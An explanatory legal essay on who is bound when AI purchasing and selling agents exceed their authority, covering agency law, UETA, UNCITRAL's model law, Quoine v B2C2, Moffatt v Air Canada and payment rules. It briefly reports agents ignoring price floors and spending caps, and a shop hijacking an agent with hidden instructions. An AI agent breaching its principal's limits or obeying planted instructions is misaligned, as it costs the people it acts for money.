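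## Who is bound when an agent exceeds its authority, and what does the law require?

A seller's price floor is an instruction to the seller's own agent. Keeping it private helps the seller get a better price, but the seller can't easily hold a buyer to a limit the buyer never saw. Suppose the agent selling the laptop ignores its $800 floor and agrees in chat to sell for $500. The seller wants to cancel, but the buyer replies that the listing invited offers, the agent accepted one, and nobody mentioned $800.

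Who wins a dispute depends on the country and the facts of the case. The best-known cases involve a trading program and an airline's chatbot, neither of which negotiated, so some of what follows is a prediction of how courts would rule.

### An employee or a tool?

If a human employee had sold the laptop, the dispute would be about authority. Actual authority is the power the principal has given, in words or by implication. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the example of telling an agent to place "my regular grocery order every Sunday", which implies some discretion over the details. An employee told not to sell the laptop for less than $800 has no actual authority to sell it for $500.

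Apparent authority exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe the agent may make the deal. For example, a shop that puts an employee behind the counter and invites customers to haggle leads them to believe the employee can agree on a price. A deal within that apparent authority binds the shop, even if the shop has privately forbidden it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) lists these rules among the grounds on which a bank or merchant might treat an AI agent's payment as its user's.

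However, lawyers don't usually regard software as an agent in this sense. It can't own money or be sued. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. On that view, the seller made the $500 sale, much as if the seller had typed the acceptance, and the floor is only a private intention. To escape the sale, the seller needs some other legal ground, usually the law of mistake. That can release a party from a contract if the other party knew, or in some countries should have known, about a fundamental error.

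| Agreed price | If the agent were an employee | If the agent is the seller's tool |
|---|---|---|
| $790 | The seller is almost certainly bound | The seller is almost certainly bound |
| $500 | Bound if the buyer could reasonably think the employee was allowed to halve the price | Bound unless the buyer knew, or perhaps should have known, that the price was a mistake |
| $5 | Probably not bound | Probably not bound |

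Both approaches depend largely on what the buyer could reasonably believe, but the tool view is usually worse for the seller. The buyer normally has to prove apparent authority, whereas under the tool view the seller has to prove a mistake. An employee also can't create apparent authority just by claiming it, so a buyer who is told "My manager has approved $500" still needs some sign of that authority from the seller. If software writes the same sentence, the seller has arguably made the statement.

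Refusing to deliver could cost the seller more than completing the sale. A seller who delivers an $800 laptop for $500 loses $300. If the sale is binding and the buyer has to pay $900 for an equivalent laptop, the seller would usually owe the $400 difference in damages. Few buyers would sue over $400, but a business that bought 200 laptops this way could claim $80,000.

The same reasoning applies to the buyer's agent that accepted $930 by email before a card with a $900 cap declined the payment. Few sellers would suspect that $930 was over a limit, so the buyer is probably bound, and the declined card doesn't undo the acceptance. If the buyer backs out and the seller gets only $880 from someone else, the seller can usually claim the $50 difference and any extra costs.

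A principal can avoid much of this risk by telling the other side about a limit. Announcing the $800 floor would weaken the seller's bargaining position, but the seller could state publicly that any price below $700 needs written confirmation. The agent could then bind the seller to a price at most $100 below the floor, and buyers would learn only that the seller treats prices below $700 as unusual. A buyer's signed mandate has a similar legal effect, because a shop that has checked its $150 cap can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $190.

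### Contracts that no person read

US law has long rejected another argument the seller might make, that there was no contract because no person agreed to the price. Every state except New York, along with the District of Columbia, has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed what they did. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A person can also make a contract with a program, as the laptop's buyer did.

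Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the commentary includes acts by the person's software. One of its examples is a computer that orders goods when stock reaches certain parameters. A sale below the floor is outside the parameters, so the example doesn't fully settle the laptop dispute. Section 9 leaves the legal effect of a message to its context and to other law, so the dispute again depends on what the buyer could reasonably believe.

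Section 10 lets people undo some errors, though it protects fewer of them than its wording might first suggest. Suppose a customer buying headphones from a shop's agent types 11 instead of 1, and the agent places the order without a confirmation step. The customer can escape the order by meeting three conditions after discovering the error:

- promptly telling the shop about the error and that they didn't intend the order;
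- taking reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if the shop asks;
- not having used the goods or gained any benefit from them.

The shop can't remove this right in its terms, but the right applies only if the customer had no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shop can therefore prevent the problem by showing the customer the order and asking for confirmation. This gives sellers a legal reason to include a confirmation step even when their own principals don't need one.

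The right covers a person's error in dealing with someone else's software. It doesn't help the seller whose own agent sold the laptop for $500, or a shopper whose own agent ordered 11 pairs of headphones. Under the commentary, the general law of mistake governs errors by software unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure. If only one side followed the procedure, that side can escape a changed or erroneous message that the procedure would have caught. Two firms whose agents trade regularly could agree to compare a hash of every order. If a fault then changed an order for 100 parts to 1,000, the firm that skipped the comparison would bear the consequences.

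### When the other side should have known

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, covers AI more directly. It is a template, so it has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 5 is much the same as section 14 of the US act. Article 7 attributes an automated action according to the parties' agreement or, if they have none, to the person who used the system for that purpose. To identify that person, UNCITRAL's guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the laptop example, all three point to the seller, even if another company built and runs the software. The seller may have a separate claim against that company, depending on their contract.

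An unexpected result doesn't prevent attribution. But article 8, which countries can choose to adopt, stops the other side from relying on an automated action if the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party didn't expect it.

The seller of the $500 laptop could fail the first test. In experiments, some models sold below cost when a written instruction was the only safeguard, and in one case this happened in more than a third of negotiations. A seller who relied on such an instruction could therefore have expected a breach. A seller who had also set the price floor in code, but whose code had an obscure bug, would have a better argument. If courts reason this way, published evidence about agents' failures will make it harder for firms to call those failures unexpected.

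The second test depends on what the buyer knows. A dealer who knows that such laptops sell for $900 has more reason to suspect a mistake than someone buying a first computer. A buyer who got the price by forging a message from the seller's boss knows that the seller didn't expect it. UNCITRAL's guide says that article 8 also covers interference by third parties, which could include hidden instructions planted by someone else.

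Article 8 might also help the firm whose purchasing agent reordered parts 40 times a minute. A supplier that normally gets two orders a day has reason to question 200 in an hour, but not three. If the agent spread its orders over enough suppliers, the firm could therefore be bound by all the orders, even though nobody at the firm wanted the parts.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, is a leading case on mistakes in trades between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept trading going. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin, and after six days few orders remained. The exchange's software then wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as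 at risk of not repaying it, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the firm's software would keep running if it had too little market data. In 13 trades, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, B2C2 sold ether worth about 12 bitcoin for more than 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

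The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was irreversible. A separate notice on its website reserved a right to cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but the court held that the notice gave Quoine no contractual right to do so. A firm that wants to be able to reverse such trades should therefore put that right in the agreement its counterparties accept.

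Quoine also argued that the trades were void for mistake. The majority answered that both programs had worked as designed, and that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the trades. To decide what B2C2 knew, the court looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, because the software always gave the same output for the same input. It asked whether he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had tried to exploit that. It found that he hadn't.

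One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He thought any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2 itself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine could easily reverse the trades without affecting any third party's rights, so Mance would have let it cancel them. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade automatically and had not bargained for a chance to check each deal before it became final.

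The two approaches could give different results if the laptop's buyer also used an agent. Suppose the buyer's agent accepts $500 in the afternoon, and the buyer reads the chat that evening and realizes the price must be an error. Under the majority's approach, what the buyer learns after the sale doesn't matter. A seller who writes before the laptop ships has a much better chance of undoing the sale under Mance's approach.

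The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody programmed it to accept $500. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose state of mind should count in such a case. One candidate is whoever set up the agent, especially if that person told it to look for pricing errors. A court might also read the agent's logs. If the buyer's agent wrote, "This must be a mistake, so accept quickly," the seller would have strong evidence. But the buyer would not have read that sentence, and a court that sees the agent as a tool may hesitate to treat its text as the buyer's knowledge. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind and decided to leave the question to judges.

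### What a chatbot told a grieving customer

An agent can cost its principal money without agreeing to anything. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot wrote that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page stating that the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the discount, which the airline refused.

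Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission," and found the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason a customer should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay interest, costs, and $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares with taxes and fees.

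The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. A price floor does not prevent this. If the agent selling the laptop gets $880 for it but wrongly says the battery is new, the seller could owe the cost of a new battery. An agent therefore also needs a check on its factual claims, such as a rule that it may describe only features in the listing.

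*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. It is a small-claims decision that other courts needn't follow, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The chatbot was also explaining a policy rather than negotiating a price. Still, a company that blames its AI can expect that argument to be rejected elsewhere too. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue, for example, that the harm had another cause.

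### When a shopper's agent overspends

For US bank accounts and debit cards, the rules on stolen cards mostly don't protect shoppers whose agent spends too much. Regulation E limits what a consumer can lose to an unauthorized transfer. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it can lose at most $50. The limit then rises to $500, and a consumer who waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorized transfer can be liable for all later transfers that prompt notice would have prevented.

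But these limits don't apply when the consumer gave someone the card and that person exceeded their authority. The official commentary in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), gives the example of a relative or colleague who spends more than the consumer allowed. The consumer bears the whole loss unless they had already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. A cardholder might therefore lose $50 if a thief spends $930, but would lose the full $930 if an agent spent it against instructions. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) interprets the rule the same way for AI agents.

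Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and software is neither, but this gap in the wording may not help the consumer. If the software is just a tool, the consumer made the payment. If the company running the software counts as the person who received the card details, the commentary makes the consumer liable when the company exceeds its authority. A transfer also isn't unauthorized if the consumer benefits from it, and a shopper who receives the goods has probably benefited.

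The law is less clear when a dishonest shop hijacks the agent with hidden instructions. A transfer is unauthorized if someone got the card details from the consumer by fraud, but in this case the shop misled the software that had the details and never got them from the consumer. Until a court or regulator settles this, someone who stops trusting an agent should tell the bank as well as turn the agent off.

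Credit cards give shoppers more protection. Under Regulation Z, a payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to Goodwin, this arguably covers payments by an agent that goes beyond its instructions. But consumers can dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. A shopper whose agent bought the wrong headphones may therefore do better by refusing the delivery than by claiming the payment was unauthorized.

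Card networks often move the cost of fraud from the merchant to the card issuer when the merchant has used an approved security check. The payment processor Worldpay says no such shift exists yet for purchases by agents. In Britain and the EU, payment rules generally require two independent proofs of the customer's identity, such as a password and a fingerprint. The law firm Pinsent Masons says it isn't clear whether the check should cover the consumer or the authority the consumer gave the agent. The UK Treasury has consulted on agentic payments, according to the payment-dispute company Chargeflow (2026).

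Businesses have less protection than consumers. Wilson Sonsini notes that for many transfers between US firms, whether a firm must accept a payment depends partly on the security procedure it agreed on with its bank. A firm that lets its agent pass that procedure on its own may have to accept the resulting payments.

### Insurance, shop terms and records

The law firm FBT Gibbons distinguishes unauthorized purchases from "misauthorized" ones, where the problem is whether the agent used its authority as the customer meant, rather than theft. American Express says in *The next generation of commerce* (2026) that it will protect eligible US cardholders against some misauthorized purchases. The protection applies when a registered agent departs from a purchase request that the customer has confirmed and the agent has sent to American Express. The customer must first try to return the item, and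 the protection then covers the full charge and other reasonable costs.

Suppose a customer confirms a request for one of three headphone models at no more than $150. If the agent buys a $190 pair, the customer should have a good claim. If it pays $147 for a pair that costs $90 elsewhere, the customer has no claim, because the agent followed the request. A request for the "best" headphones may not qualify for protection, because nobody can verify whether the agent got it wrong. The protection therefore covers purchases that break the customer's limits but not bad bargains, which studies of newer models suggest are more common.

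American Express announced the plan in April as a future benefit, and it can change the terms. Relatively few people were using agents to shop at the time (Fortune, 2026), so the promise costs the company little for now. It may become less generous if claims grow.

PYMNTS reports that some retailers, such as Target, treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. In its example, a customer gives an agent $3,000 to book a vacation. The agent might choose a nonrefundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip into several charges without asking. The customer approved the budget but none of those choices, and often no record shows who decided what.

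The Legal Context Protocol is meant to supply that record. It stores the terms the merchant offered and those the agent accepted, and it holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. If the customer had asked for a refundable fare, the record could prove that the agent ignored the request. It could also help the airline by proving that the agent accepted a nonrefundable fare. A good record makes disputes quicker to settle, but someone still has to decide who pays for a choice the customer neither approved nor forbade.

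Firms that trade often can agree in advance on when an agent's orders bind them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute hadn't approved them as of the May draft. For example, a buyer and a supplier could agree that orders over $5,000 don't bind either side until a named person confirms them, and that either side has an hour to cancel an order priced more than 30% above or below last month's average. The first term would require the supplier to respect the buyer's internal limit. The second would give both sides a chance to review an unusual price and cancel, which Quoine lacked.

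### Does the law require a human in the loop?

The EU's AI Act does not class agents that negotiate ordinary purchases as "high-risk", so they fall outside article 14, which requires human oversight only of high-risk systems. Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Shopping agents aren't on the list, as Chargeflow notes, and neither is bargaining with suppliers. People who say the act requires human oversight of negotiating agents, as many do, may be thinking of article 14.

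A few negotiating agents would probably qualify as high-risk because of what they negotiate. Zhao and Li's GAIA screens a job candidate and then discusses the salary, and Annex III covers systems that evaluate candidates. An agent that sets a consumer's loan rate by judging whether they can repay would probably qualify too. The same software could therefore be high-risk when used for hiring but not when used to buy laptops.

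Even then, article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The system must be designed so that people can monitor it, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. A company could meet much of that with good alerts and a stop button. The Annex III rules also won't apply until December 2, 2027, under an amendment that took effect in July 2026. Article 50 already affects ordinary sales agents, and it requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious.

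Singapore's IMDA framework, described earlier, comes closer to requiring approval, but it is voluntary. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, including the rules against misleading customers. Those rules still apply when a firm uses software to talk to customers, but they don't require a person to review each conversation. For most purchases, then, the law lets the principal decide when the agent must hand off to a person, and the principal bears the consequences.

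### Should approval be mandatory?

The case for a legal duty to get human approval starts with consumers, who can be fully liable for an agent's overspending and may not understand that when they hand over a card. PYMNTS reports that only 23% of Americans trust AI to handle payments. Approval would let consumers stop a bad purchase before they owe anything. It would also protect people on the other side of the deal, such as the Stockholm café's suppliers, because a firm has little reason to consider their losses when it sets its own handoff threshold.

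The case against requiring approval for every purchase is partly about cost. Suppose a household's agent makes 200 purchases a year at $30 each, 2% are wrong, and each wrong one wastes half its price. The household loses $60 a year. If approving a purchase takes 30 seconds and the household values its time at $20 an hour, approving all of them costs about $33. A careful person who catches 70% of the mistakes saves $42, only about $9 more than the approvals cost. Someone who catches only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's coding study, saves about $8, which is less than the approvals cost.

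Suppose the agent also makes ten $400 purchases with the same error rate. The expected loss is $40, and spending a minute on each approval costs $3.33. Even the inattentive person saves $5.44. A rule covering only large purchases, or ones the customer can't return, would therefore keep much of the benefit while giving people fewer requests to ignore.

Mandatory approval could also leave consumers worse off in a dispute. A shopper who taps "yes" without noticing the word "nonrefundable" gives the airline better evidence of consent than the agent's choice alone would. If lawmakers require approval, they should also specify what the screen must show, and they shouldn't treat a tap as consent to terms the screen left out.

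The argument for a general duty is weaker for deals between businesses. Firms can write confirmation rules into their contracts, and a ban on unapproved deals would cover simple reordering programs that have worked for decades. A firm that must pay for the mistakes of an agent it deploys already has a reason to install a cheap price check. That incentive fails when the firm can't pay, or when the losses fall on people who have no contract with it.
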